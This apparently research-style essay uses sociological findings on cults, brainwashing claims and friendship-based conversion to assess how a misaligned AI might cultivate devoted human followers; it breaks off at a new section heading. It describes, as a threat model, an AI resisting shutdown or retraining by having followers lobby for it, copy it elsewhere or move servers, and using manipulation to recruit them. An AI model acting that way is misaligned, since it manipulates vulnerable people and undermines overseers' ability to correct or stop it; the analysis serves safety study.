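# Cults, charismatic leaders and high-demand groups as models for followings raised by an AI

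## What high-demand groups are, and what a following raised by an AI would be

A high-demand group expects its members to give it much of their time and money, to obey it, and to give up many of their outside ties. Such groups include religious communes, political cells and therapy circles, and the everyday word for nearly all of them is "cult". Sociologists and psychologists have studied them closely since the 1960s, mostly to find out why people join and how much harm results. Lately some writers on AI safety have become interested in them because they fear that an AI system with aims of its own could gain human helpers much as the founders of these groups did, by inspiring a devotion that makes people willing to act for it. Judging the comparison requires knowing what the older groups were like and how good the evidence about them is.

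### Cult, sect and new religious movement

Sociologists of religion have long used "cult" as a technical term, and some still do. Pitchford, Bader and Stark (2001), in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, classify religious organisations by whether they support the norms of the surrounding society and whether their beliefs are traditional there. A church supports the norms. A sect is at odds with them but keeps traditional beliefs, typically because it broke away from a church in a dispute over doctrine or conduct. A cult is also at odds with the norms, but its beliefs are new to that society, either invented or imported. The same group can therefore be classified differently in different countries. The International Society for Krishna Consciousness (Hare Krishna) is a sect in India and a cult in France, and Catholicism is a cult wherever missionaries bring it to a non-Christian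 country.

That scheme leaves out leaders, obedience and harm, which are what most people mean by the word. EBSCO's reference article *Churches, Denominations, Sects, & Cults* is closer to common usage. It describes cults as groups that have a charismatic leader, require total commitment and recruit aggressively, often by manipulation. The definitions differ, so two people can agree that a group is a cult and mean quite different things.

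The word "cult" is also an insult. Richardson (1993), in *Definitions of Cult*, traced how it changed from a technical term to a term of abuse, and argued that scholars should stop using it and courts should exclude it. There is decent evidence of this hostility. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports a survey that Albert Gollin ran in Washington, DC, in January 1979, two months after more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died with him at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Gollin asked residents about a list of religious movements, one of which did not exist. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter disapproved of it. People now use the word similarly in politics, and which groups they call cults depends heavily on their own party. In October 2025, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think the average person is susceptible to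 cult recruitment* found that 71% of Democrats but 13% of Republicans call MAGA, Donald Trump's movement, a cult, while 39% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats call the Democratic Party one.

Some people still want to use the word "cult". Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *'Cult' rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, think it is unhelpful as a scholarly category. But drawing on Susannah Crockford's work on the conspiracy movement QAnon, they note that former members can find it empowering as a name for what happened to them. *The C Word* (2024), an LSE blog post, argues that scholars should learn how ex-members use the term before condemning it.

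The usual replacement for "cult" is "new religious movement", a neutral term for a recently founded religion. Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *New Religious Movements* applies it mainly to groups that appeared or grew quickly in the West from the mid-1960s, with first-generation converts as their base. The term avoids the insult, but it is so broad that it can cover both a business that sells weekend self-improvement courses and a commune that takes its members' houses. The groups of interest here are closer to what Wallis (1984), in *Three Types of New Religious Movement*, called world-rejecting movements. Their members live in the community, usually work for it, and may break with family, friends and career, while the movement fills almost every hour of their day. In Jones's People's Temple, families signed over homes, property and pay-checks. "High-demand group" describes these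 demands directly. It also leaves open whether the group has a religion, and an AI's followers might well have none.

### Audiences, clients and agents

Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, two American sociologists, graded cults by how much organisation and commitment they involve. An audience cult has almost none. *Cults and Sects*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a popular author or lecturer's following, whose readers may all meditate in the same way but feel no need to organise. A client cult sells courses or rituals. Its sellers are organised but its buyers only loosely so, as with est, a self-development course of the 1970s. A cult movement aims to meet all its adherents' spiritual needs. One example is the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea and whose committed members in the 1970s lived together and worked for it full-time.

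In Bainbridge and Stark's *Cult Formation* (1979), cults trade in "compensators", promises of rewards that are distant or that nobody can check, which people value as they would an IOU. A magical cure for headaches is a narrow compensator, and heaven is the broadest. Groups that start with narrow compensators often move towards broad ones. Dianetics, for example, began as a set of therapeutic techniques and became the Church of Scientology.

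Popular chatbots already have many users and paying clients, so an AI can clearly reach the two lower levels. Whether it can reach the top level is uncertain, and human founders have struggled to attract many people at that level. Barker estimated in 1986 that individual movements seldom had more than a few thousand members and that many never had a hundred at once; even the Unification Church never had more than ten thousand full-time members in the West. Commitment also varies within a movement, which usually has a small core of highly committed people and a much larger band of affiliates, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society.

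The best-known account of the difference between core and band comes from the Unification Church's first years in America. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) drew on participant observation of its small West Coast group from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time it had 21 converts. Professing the doctrine was not enough to identify a convert, since the core members thought several people who professed it were insincere. Requiring action would have excluded four people who had done nothing for the group but whom every core member accepted as believers. Lofland and Stark therefore distinguished two degrees of conversion. A verbal convert professes the belief and the core members think him sincere, but he plays no active part. A total convert also shows commitment in what he does, which in this group generally meant living in a shared house, paying wages from a menial job into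 the common treasury and spending all spare time looking for recruits.

Lofland and Stark called the total convert a "deployable agent", a term they borrowed from the sociologist Philip Selznick for someone the group can send to do things. Belief alone was not enough to produce one, and they attributed the change to daily contact with people who were already committed. Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies of conversion and found that this contact and personal bonds were the only parts of their model that seemed indispensable.

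To get help, an AI would need deployable agents, followers who will do things for it, such as move a server. A man who tells his friends that a chatbot is conscious, but does nothing when it asks him for a favour, is a verbal convert. He is still of some use, because talk can recruit others and a large enough crowd of sympathisers can put pressure on a company or a legislature.

### What would count as an AI's following

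A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might want people to do things it cannot do itself, such as opening a locked door, plugging in a machine or signing a lease. People also have votes, jobs and passwords. An AI facing shutdown or retraining would benefit from an employee who argued for keeping it, and more from one who copied it to another computer. An AI with money could hire people for much of this, but hiring works badly when the task is illegal or has to stay secret, because a hired person may ask what the job is for, take a better offer or call the police. A devotee is less likely to do any of these. These are only reasons an AI might want followers, and they would weaken if robots or other AI systems could do the same work.

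An AI-cultivated following is a set of people who meet three conditions: they make real sacrifices, they do so to serve an AI's aims, and they do so because of a relationship that the AI built or steered.

1. The AI built the relationship or steered it. It need not have started the acquaintance, but its own conduct must explain why the tie is strong or where it leads.
2. The followers bear costs, in money, time, reputation, safety or other relationships, for which nobody pays them back.
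3. Their acts serve the AI's aims. An aim here is an outcome towards which the system's behaviour reliably pushes, whether or not anything in the machine resembles wanting.

A fan who pays for a chatbot subscription and talks to the chatbot for three hours every night is partly like a follower. The chatbot's conversation built his attachment, and he gives up money and his evenings for it. But he doesn't serve the chatbot. He is pleasing himself and enriching the vendor, and he advances no aim of the chatbot's unless the conversation itself counts as one. He would become a follower if the chatbot asked him to campaign against its retirement and he neglected his job to do so. Fans are the natural pool to recruit followers from because only one request and one act of compliance separate the two.

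A paid errand-runner shows the reverse pattern. Someone who collects a parcel for an AI through a gig-work site serves its aims, perhaps better than any believer would. But the fee compensates him for his effort, and he would have done the same for any customer. He is a contractor and will stop working for the AI if it no longer pays him.

A sect might also form around an AI that never asked for worship. Its members could be total converts, living together with their savings gone, but the group would still fall outside the definition because human founders built the bonds and decided what the AI supposedly wanted. Any benefit to the AI from the members' labour would be accidental. If the AI began to answer the worshippers and set them tasks, the group would become its following under the words "or steered" in the definition, even though the AI had not founded it.

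The hardest case to classify is a group whose human leader takes orders from an AI. The leader counts as part of the AI's following if the AI cultivated him and did not merely pay him. The members are devoted to him and may never have heard of the AI. They count if the AI also shapes how he wins their devotion, for example by writing his sermons and choosing whom he should befriend. If the AI only tells him what to do with a group he raised himself, the members do not count, even if he does. Indirect command is common in human groups too. The American converts whom Lofland and Stark studied were attached to a missionary they called Miss Lee, while the messiah she served lived in Korea. Those converts knew whom they ultimately served, but the members in the imagined case might not. Whether the AI cultivated the members matters little to a potential victim, since the group can do as much damage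 either way. It does affect how to detect such a group, because the signs that an AI controls a leader differ from the signs that a thousand people are each privately attached to one.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything known about how such followings form comes from human groups, and every method of studying those groups distorts the findings. Participant observation, in which the researcher spends months among the members, gives the richest detail, but it is slow and tends to cover one small group at a time. Stark later conceded, in an article with Pitchford and Bader, that he and Lofland had relied on narrative notes and collected far too little data on people who spent time with the group but never joined. Without that data, researchers can't tell how those who joined differed from those who didn't. Barker thought the shortage of control groups was the most serious fault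 of the whole field. She remarked that some explanations were so broad that a reader of the sociological literature might wonder why every young adult had not joined a cult. Groups also manage what visiting researchers see. Stephen Gregg, who did fieldwork with the Church of Scientology, describes how groups introduce scholars to their enthusiastic members, and Thomas and Graham-Hyde report the same from their own research.

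Surveys and interviews reach more people, but a survey of members misses everyone who has left. Members' accounts also tend to follow the group's doctrine. A convert will describe a search for truth and leave out the friend who brought him along, so Pitchford and colleagues advise asking where he first met the group and whom he already knew in it.

Ex-members can describe what current members will not, but their accounts vary greatly with how they left. From the early 1970s, some families had members kidnapped and held until they renounced the faith, a practice called "deprogramming". Research that Barker reviews repeatedly found that people who left voluntarily condemned their old movement considerably less than deprogrammed people did. This difference alone does not show whose account is more accurate. Captors who spent days arguing that the faith was a fraud may have shaped what their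 captives later said about it, and families may also have turned to kidnapping mainly in the worst cases. Either way, a study that draws mainly on deprogrammed people will describe a movement more negatively than one that draws on other ex-members. According to Barker, supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied heavily on deprogrammed people and rarely studied current members.

Sociologists erred in the other direction. Bryan Wilson described the testimony of outspoken former members as rehearsed "atrocity stories", and Thomas and Graham-Hyde argue that the field came to favour current members' accounts far too much, though these are no less partial. They also cite an estimate by Gregg and George Chryssides that only about 0.23% of former members in the United Kingdom criticise their movement in public. Most of the others may have had nothing dramatic to tell, but some may have kept silent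 out of shame, so the figure is a poor measure of contentment.

Court records are the most partisan source. Parents sought custody of their adult children, movements sued over deprogramming, and academics testified as experts on both sides. Lawyers choose witnesses who help their client, and groups without disputes rarely end up in court.

The scholars' independence was also disputed. Several movements, especially the Unification Church, paid for academic conferences and for publishing the proceedings. In 1983 the journal *Sociological Analysis* devoted an issue to whether scholars should attend. James Beckford, Irving Horowitz and Thomas Robbins argued against attending, for different reasons, while Barker, Wallis and Wilson defended it. Barker therefore took part in the dispute she reports, and her study of the Unification Church is central to the case against the brainwashing theory. Anyone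 who suspects that hospitality influenced her findings has good reason to check whether scholars who stayed away found the same.

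## Brainwashing as an explanation of why people join

In arguments about cults, the brainwashing claim is that techniques of influence can install beliefs or obedience that a person did not freely choose. In the 1970s and 1980s, much of the American public accepted this as the reason young people joined groups such as the Unification Church. In a survey of 383 people in Nevada, reported in 1991, 78% said they believed in brainwashing, and 30% agreed that a religious cult needed it to make someone join. If the claim were entirely true, a persuader with the right techniques could convert anyone, and an AI that learned them could choose its helpers purely for their usefulness. Most sociologists who studied the question rejected the claim on good evidence, but that evidence rules out less than they sometimes thought.

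### Thought reform in China

Edward Hunter, an American journalist, introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in a newspaper article in September 1950. Schein's *Brainwashing* traced it to the Chinese phrase *hsi nao*, "wash brain". Schein thought the word best suited to "thought reform", the Chinese Communists' programme of political indoctrination for people who had not grown up in a Communist society. The Korean War made the word famous. Captured American airmen confessed to germ warfare, other prisoners signed peace petitions, and 21 Americans refused to go home when the war ended. Many Americans concluded that the Chinese had found a way to control people's minds.

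Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, was one of two researchers who interviewed captives soon after their release. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) draws on his long clinical interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, many of whom he contacted again in 1958. The Westerners had come out of Chinese prisons, where the procedure ran roughly as follows. Interrogators demanded a confession without telling the prisoner what his crime was. Between sessions, cellmates who were further along in their own reform denounced him for hours, and he often wore chains and got little sleep. Once he began to confess, his treatment improved. He then spent months or years in group study, rewriting the confession until he could describe his whole past life as a crime against the Chinese people. Lifton interpreted this as a symbolic death and rebirth, driven by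 guilt.

Nearly all the prisoners confessed to something, but lasting conversion was rare. One exception was a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon, who still held his new views years later. Lifton sorted the Westerners by their responses into the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. He judged the programme a failure as a way of winning Westerners over to Communism.

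Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view. His *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) drew on only 15 American civilians released from Chinese prisons, but he had earlier interviewed soldiers returning from the Korean camps. He concluded that the camps combined intensive indoctrination with skilled attacks on the prisoners' social order. The Chinese separated leaders from their men, recruited informers and withheld mail, so a prisoner could neither trust his friends nor hear from his family. Many prisoners collaborated under these conditions, mostly without changing their ideology. The 21 who stayed behind were among several thousand American prisoners.

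These samples are far too small to yield a success rate, and Lifton's was also skewed. His Chinese subjects had left for Hong Kong, and anyone the "revolutionary universities" had thoroughly persuaded had little reason to leave, so he was unlikely to meet such people. The studies do show that force can get compliance from almost anyone, and that people can comply without changing their beliefs. A CIA review of Schein's book accepted that a prisoner could hardly avoid producing some sort of confession, but left open how far he had to accommodate his captors against his will.

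Lifton's most lasting contribution was a list of eight features of what he called ideological totalism, the kind of environment in which thought reform takes place:

- Milieu control. The group controls what members read, hear and say, and tries to control their private thoughts as well.
- Mystical manipulation. Leaders stage events that look spontaneous, and members take them as signs of a higher purpose.
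- The demand for purity. Everything is either pure or impure, and members must strive for a purity that nobody attains.
- The cult of confession. Members confess constantly, sometimes to things they never did.
- The "sacred science". The doctrine is beyond question and also has the supposed authority of science.
- Loading the language. Stock phrases cut an argument short.
- Doctrine over person. When a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience has to give way.
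- The dispensing of existence. The group decides who has a right to exist, and outsiders may not.

Critics of cults still use this list. It describes surroundings but doesn't estimate how many people those surroundings convert. A strict monastery has several of the features, yet most of its visitors don't stay. Lifton was wary of how people used his work. He wrote in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* that "brainwashing" was an imprecise term of questionable usefulness, and in 1985 he disowned the term's use in legal attacks on cults. However, he had testified about coercive persuasion at the 1976 trial of Patty Hearst, an heiress who took part in a bank robbery with the armed group that had kidnapped her. He also discussed American religious cults in a new preface to the book's 1989 reissue.

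### Affection in place of force

Unlike Hearst, recruits to the Unification Church were generally neither abducted nor locked up, so anyone who wanted to apply the Chinese research to them had to explain how it could work without imprisonment. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who interviewed many former cult members, and Richard Ofshe, a sociologist at Berkeley, offered an explanation. They thought the Communist programmes had mainly attacked political opinions, which are peripheral to a person's sense of who he is. The newer groups, in their view, attacked what is central to it: his confidence in his own judgement, his feelings and his understanding of his past. These groups used affection and guilt instead of force. A recruit feels loved when he goes along and ashamed when he doubts, and since everyone around him seems to agree, he has no one with whom to test the doubt. Singer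 and Ofshe argued that this could be more effective than imprisonment.

An AI that only talks to people could not reproduce a Chinese prison, so theirs is the account to examine. People have used "brainwashing" for two different propositions about such groups:

1. The strong version: some techniques will, without physical force, convert almost anyone exposed to them, whatever that person wanted beforehand.
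2. The weak version: some groups' methods cause some people to join who otherwise would not have, though the effect may be small and will vary from person to person.

Critics and defenders of the theory disagree about whether anyone held the strong version. Two critics, Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins, accused Singer and Ofshe of a "hard determinism" that treated converts as robots, and contrasted it with the softer view in Lifton and Schein. Defenders replied that no responsible advocate had claimed it worked on everyone. But many uses of the theory required something close to the strong version. Parents who asked a judge for custody of an adult son had to argue that he could not have chosen the group for himself, because showing that the group had slightly influenced his choice would not have been enough.

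Both versions try to explain why people join. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki later reworked brainwashing into a theory of why members find it hard to leave, and that theory cannot be tested with recruitment figures.

### How many people the workshops converted

The best-known figures come from Barker's study of the Unification Church. Critics believed the church brainwashed people at its residential workshops. Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended an overnight workshop in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement, about 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members in 1981. She concluded that mind control could hardly be an adequate explanation of membership.

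Secondary accounts of her study do not entirely agree. According to a passage quoted in an old copy of Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, "fewer than 25%" of people at two-day retreats joined for more than a week, which is a much looser bound than 8%. The passage also gives 5% as the share who were full-time members after a year, which is consistent with under 4% after two. Of everyone who had visited one of the church's centres at least once, it puts the share in the movement two years later at fewer than one in two hundred.

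The psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested people at several points during the Unification Church's 21-day workshop sequences in America. His *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) reports that 71% dropped out after the first two days, 20% left later, and 9% eventually joined. The 29% who continued after the first weekend already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who had gone home. The late dropouts were as convinced of the beliefs and as attached to the group as the eventual joiners, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it.

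Both sets of figures count against the strong version. Galanter's figures weaken the objection that most of Barker's subjects left before the techniques had time to work. The people who stayed past the first weekend had more exposure to the techniques and were already well disposed to the church, yet more than two-thirds of them (20 of every 29) declined to join. A longer programme might have recruited more of them, but a method that works only on people who choose to stay is much weaker than the strong version requires.

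The same figures are compatible with the weak version. They show that a method that usually fails with any one person can still recruit many people if it is used on enough of them. A recruiter who wanted one particular guest to join would probably have failed. At Barker's rates, though, a centre that put 1,000 guests through its workshops could expect nearly 40 of them to be members two years later, and the movement's committed members commonly worked for it full-time. Such a method would be less useful to an AI that needed the one engineer who holds a password than to one that needed any few of its many users.

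Neither study can show how many of those members joined because of the workshop. Everyone in the figures had accepted an invitation, and some were probably looking for a religious community. They might have joined this one after a plain lecture, or joined a different one. The workshop's techniques could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the 4% who stayed, with self-selection accounting for the rest. Galanter's finding about outside ties is also ambiguous, because people with few friends may be easier to influence or may just have less to lose by moving into a shared house.

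To separate these explanations, a researcher would need a comparison group. He could randomly split people who had agreed to attend, send half to the usual workshop and half to an event with the same doctrine but without the isolation, careful hospitality or pressure to stay, and count the members in each half two years later. Neither Barker nor Galanter did this, and the ethical objections are obvious. Galanter did compare his subjects with matched nonmembers, which helps to show how members differ from other people, but not what the same people would have done without the workshop.

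### Richardson's critique and Langone's reply

Richardson, the sociologist who wanted courts to stop using the word "cult", was equally critical of "brainwashing". Some of his arguments are about who benefits from the theory. It lets parents blame the group for their child's decision, lets ex-members blame the group for a decision they regret, and gives deprogrammers a defence if they are arrested for kidnapping. These benefits are a good reason to check the theory carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

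His arguments from the evidence are better. He pointed out that the Chinese studies had found compliance but little lasting change, so they were a poor basis for a theory of sincere and lasting conversion. The studies were also very small, and Lifton described only 11 of his 40 subjects in detail, though samples that small can't disprove thought reform either. He cited evidence that converts were predisposed to join before they met a recruiter, for example by the youthful idealism found among Unification Church members, and that many were "seekers" who used a movement to change themselves in ways they had planned. He also argued that the movements would have been far larger if their techniques were as powerful as critics feared.

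Richardson also cited studies in which members appeared to benefit psychologically, including Galanter's finding of a "relief effect", a fall in distress after joining. These findings count against the view that membership is always harmful. They have less bearing on how people came to join, because people can be manipulated into joining a group that then does them good.

His hardest point to answer is that deprogrammed ex-members had often learned the brainwashing theory from the deprogrammers who held them captive. The early data relied heavily on such people. In a survey of 426 former members by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague, 70% had been deprogrammed and 44% came from the Unification Church alone. Michael Langone, a psychologist and prominent critic of cults, later surveyed 301 people from 101 groups, and the corresponding figures were 13% and 5%. The picture of cult recruitment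 that spread in the late 1970s was therefore based largely on one church, and in particular on its camp at Boonville in northern California, which fitted the brainwashing model better than almost any other group.

Langone thought the sociologists had misread Barker's numbers. He argued that nearly 4% was a strikingly high share of guests to be members two years after a brief workshop. At the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, only about 1% of the audience came forward to commit themselves, and they went back to their jobs and families afterwards. The workshop's share was almost four times as high, and its recruits had given up their ordinary lives.

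Langone was right that 4% is a lot, considering what members gave up. His comparison with Graham is weaker, because a stadium audience includes many committed Christians who have no reason to come forward, whereas the workshop guests had already met a recruiter and agreed to spend a night away from home. The figure falls below 0.5% if we count everyone who ever visited a Unification Church centre, and it would be lower still if we counted everyone a recruiter stopped in the street. The fact that most guests left doesn't prove that the workshops achieved nothing, but Langone's argument doesn't establish that the workshops' techniques were the reason the others stayed.

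Other defenders of the theory compared mind control to Tylenol, which doctors do not call useless just because some headaches persist. But researchers have tested Tylenol against a placebo, and mind control has had no comparable test. The same defenders also defined mind control by its conditions rather than its results, just as a fishing net is still a net when small fish swim through it. Mind control can be defined that way, but then saying that a group practises it only describes the group's methods and leaves open whether they work.

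They also asked what else could explain more than 900 deaths at Jonestown. The deaths are evidence about obedience in an isolated settlement, although Barker notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen and that several people were shot while trying to escape. But they are weak evidence about recruitment, because the adults had typically joined years earlier, under different conditions.

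In 1995 Barker admitted that the sociologists' bias was partly a reaction to deprogramming and the anticult movement's one-sidedness. These had offended her and several colleagues, who had sometimes responded by selecting material in an unbalanced way. There is also no good evidence for the rival idea that converts are unusually weak people. Barker reports that psychological tests comparing them with the general population gave it little support.

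### The dispute reaches the courts

By the 1980s former members were suing movements for large sums, and the courts needed to know whether psychologists accepted the theory. The American Psychological Association had set up a task force on "deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control", known as DIMPAC, which Singer chaired and which included Langone. In February 1987, before ruling on the task force's report, the association joined a brief to the California Supreme Court arguing that Singer's theory lacked scientific acceptance. It withdrew from the brief the following month. In May its Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility rejected the report as lacking scientific rigour and even-handedness. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so its decision was not a finding on whether brainwashing occurs. Critics of the theory have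 tended to quote the rejection, while supporters have tended to quote the board's statement that it lacked information.

The California case was *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988). David Molko, a recent law graduate, and Tracy Leal, a student, had joined the Unification Church after recruiters hid which organisation they belonged to. Both eventually learned the truth and stayed, which would normally have defeated a fraud claim. They argued that by then the church's techniques had left them unable to decide independently. The lower courts dismissed the main claims, but the state's Supreme Court revived the fraud claims, reasoning that because experts disagreed about brainwashing, a jury should decide whether it had happened here. The court specified that the church could be liable for deceiving people about its identity but not for its beliefs. The parties settled, so no jury decided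 the question.

*United States v. Fishman* (1990) had the opposite outcome. Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with mail fraud over false claims in shareholder lawsuits, and he pleaded insanity on the ground that the Church of Scientology had subjected him to thought reform. A federal judge in California refused to let Singer and Ofshe testify to that theory, because scientists did not generally accept extending it from prisoners to people who had not been physically coerced. The decision made such testimony much harder to use in American courts. It adds little evidence about psychology, since the judge was assessing whether experts agreed, and they had no controlled studies to draw on. Singer and Ofshe later sued the American Psychological Association, the American Sociological Association and several scholars for conspiring to discredit them, and lost.

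### France and Victoria

Some lawmakers have returned to the idea of brainwashing, usually without using the word. In France, *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* created an offence of psychological or physical subjection. It consists of using serious or repeated pressure, or techniques capable of altering a person's judgement, to place or keep that person in a state of subjection. The subjection must also seriously damage the victim's health or lead him to do, or fail to do, something gravely harmful to himself. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the victim is a minor, if the offender leads a group devoted to such subjection, or if the offender acts through an online service or digital medium.

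France already had an offence of abusing a person's weakness, which an anti-cult law of 2001 had extended to people in a state of subjection. In the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à renforcer la lutte contre les dérives sectaires*, the government argued that the wording of this offence was no longer adequate. The new article makes it a crime to create or maintain the subjection itself. It requires proof that the techniques worked on this victim, but not that they would work on most people, so a French court can convict without accepting the strong version of the brainwashing claim. It is unclear how an expert could prove that the techniques worked, since nobody can observe what the victim would have done without them.

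The Australian state of Victoria has gone less far. Its parliament opened an inquiry into cults and organised fringe groups in April 2025. The final report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), advises against defining "cult" in law and recommends work towards a new offence of group-based coercion that would apply whatever a group believed. Prosecutors would have to prove a sustained pattern of conduct, and control so pervasive that it suppressed the victim's capacity to live, think or act independently of the group. Consent produced by the coercion would be no defence. Any case that met this high threshold would come close to what the strong version of the brainwashing explanation claims, though the offence concerns life inside a group more than the decision to join.

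None of this is law yet. The committee tabled its report, with 39 recommendations, on 29 July 2026, and the government has six months to respond, according to the parliament's page on the *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026). The committee wants the Victorian Law Reform Commission to report on options by July 2028 and the government to introduce legislation by February 2029.

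The committee drew on 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire, in which 94.9% of respondents reported psychological harm. Answering was voluntary, and people whom a group had hurt had the most reason to do so, so the percentage can't be generalised to all members. The accounts are more useful for understanding how people joined. Most of those who described their own experience had not realised at the time that they were being recruited, and most had joined through a relative or someone else they already trusted.

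## Friendship as the route into a group

Most of the Victorian respondents had joined through someone they already trusted, which is the usual way into many kinds of groups. Sociologists who rejected the brainwashing theory made these relationships their main explanation of conversion. They argue that people often form an affective bond with a member (an emotional tie such as friendship, love or kinship) before they adopt the group's beliefs. A recruiter who works this way needs time with the recruit more than any special technique. Chatbots already keep many people company, so an AI might be able to recruit in the same way, depending on why friendship leads people to join.

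### Seven steps to conversion

The best-known version of the argument is the model that Lofland and Stark built from the Unification Church's first American converts. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion*, an entry by Richardson, it is the most often cited model in the history of the field. Lofland and Stark pictured it as a funnel. The group hoped to convert all of America, so every American was in principle a potential recruit, and each of seven conditions reduced the number:

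1. Tension. The person feels an acute and lasting gap between his life and the life he wants.
2. A religious way of solving problems. He looks for causes and cures in an unseen realm, where others might turn to psychiatry or politics.
3. Seeking. Conventional churches have disappointed him, and he has started to look for something better.
4. A turning point. When he meets the group, some part of his old life has just ended or is about to end, perhaps because he has moved, lost a job or left college.
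5. An affective bond. He becomes attached to at least one member, or already was.
6. Weak outside ties. Nobody close to him outside the group is in a position to hold him back.
7. Intensive interaction. He has daily or even hourly contact with total converts.

The first three conditions describe the person before he meets the group, and the other four describe his circumstances at the time and his interactions with the members. The first six are enough to make him a verbal convert, and the seventh makes him a deployable agent.

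A convert whom Lofland and Stark call Elmer passed through all seven. He thought of himself as an intellectual and inventor, but he had failed at one university after a semester and lasted only a semester at a state college. He owned a large library although he could barely read, subscribed to magazines about flying saucers and the occult, and was collecting parts for a tiny helicopter to herd cattle. When he met Miss Lee, the group's missionary, early in 1960, he was back on his parents' farm and working in a plywood factory. The meeting followed what he described as a desperate prayer for truth, and he recalled wanting to unite with her before he fully understood her message. The only friend of his mentioned in the account, a workmate called Merwin, was converting too and so was unlikely to object. For many months Elmer believed without doing much about it. He became a total convert, at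 26, only after he and Miss Lee had both moved in with Merwin and Merwin's wife.

Attachment came before belief in other cases as well. Lester, a graduate student in linguistics, still had intellectual objections weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee. A newly married student at the state university had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee and had begun to accept the doctrine, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He didn't lose the belief completely until months later. Lofland and Stark concluded that the final step of conversion was coming "to accept the opinions of one's friends".

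All this rests on one small group. Lofland and Stark had full information on all seven conditions for 15 of its first 21 converts. All 15 fitted the model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lofland and Stark had derived the model from the same people. They also claimed that the seven conditions together were sufficient. To test that, they would have had to find people who met all seven and check whether any of them stayed out. They interviewed some people who had taken an interest but never joined, and describe a few of them, but they report complete information only on the 15 converts. The seventh condition, intensive interaction, also overlaps with the outcome it is meant to explain. In this group a total convert was, more or less, someone who lived with the other members, and living with them was also the main form of intensive interaction. The order of events in one case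 helps a little to separate the two. One woman stayed in her own flat for about 11 months while members urged her to move in. Her belief was lukewarm until she did, and within two months she was completely dedicated.

Lofland and Stark said their model might not generalise. They also thought the group offered potential converts few, if any, advantages over its rivals, other than being there and ready to make friends.

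### Friends, relatives and strangers

In 1980 Stark published a test of the importance of friendship on a much larger body of data. He and Bainbridge had obtained the Mormon Church's records for all its missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977, and compared how missionaries had met potential recruits. *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (Everton, 2013) gives the results. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, 0.1% of contacts ended in a conversion. When a member had suggested the person, the rate was 7% if the missionaries withheld the member's name and 8% if they mentioned it. When the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, the rate was close to 50%. Jehovah's Witnesses have similar trouble converting strangers. A blog post, *Long-shot door-to-door evangelism* (2009), reports Laurence Iannaccone and Stark's finding that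 even a dedicated Witness has about a 95% chance of converting nobody in a given year.

The success rate was therefore about 500 times as high in a friend's home as on a doorstep, but friendship can't account for the whole difference. People who come to a friend's house to meet missionaries have usually agreed to hear them out, and some are already half persuaded. The member also chooses whom to invite. The referrals show how large this effect could be. When missionaries visited a referred person without naming the member, that person didn't know a friend had arranged the visit, yet was 70 times as likely to convert as a stranger. Naming the member raised the success rate by only one percentage point. Either members were good at picking likely people, or knowing a Mormon had already made those people more receptive.

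Stark and Bainbridge found that the Mormon church's official magazine had printed detailed instructions for recruiting through friendship. Members were to build close ties with outsiders, avoid or play down religion while doing so, and only later reveal that they were Mormons.

Also in 1980, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how a range of movements, including Catholic Pentecostals and the March of Dimes charity, had found their members. All but one had recruited more than half their members through relatives, friends and acquaintances, and several had recruited over 90% that way. The exception was Hare Krishna, whose members had to cut their ties to outsiders and so looked for recruits in public places instead. Everton thinks this is why the movement stayed small.

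Hare Krishna's difficulty points to a drawback of the sixth condition. People with few outside ties are easier to convert, but they are poor recruiters because they have nobody to introduce. Stark argues in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that a movement that depends on befriending isolated people will grow very slowly, since each new member must come from a friendship with another stranger, and the existing members are not good at making friends. Early Mormonism did not have this problem. According to Stark's *The Basis of Mormon Success*, it grew from six members at the start to 62 by September 1830, and most of the newcomers were close friends and immediate relatives.

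The pattern extends to violent movements. Marc Sageman studied members of what he called the global Salafi jihad, the network around al-Qaeda, and found that 83% had joined through some kind of social tie. According to Everton's *Networks and Religion*, Sageman concluded that anger at American policy and other broad causes may have enlarged the pool of potential recruits, but that generally only those with a tie to the movement joined.

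Sageman's percentage can't by itself show that personal ties lead people to join, because it describes only people who joined. If 83% of similar men who stayed at home also had a friend or cousin in the movement, the tie would not explain why some joined and others didn't. The sociologist Doug McAdam's work on Freedom Summer, a campaign that sent students to help Black Americans register to vote, is better evidence because it also considered students who did not take part. He found that the main difference was whether a student had a tie to someone who was going or was otherwise involved in the civil rights movement. Even this does not quite prove that the ties caused students to join, because friends tend to resemble each other and may join the same movement because of an outlook they already shared.

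### Which conditions survived

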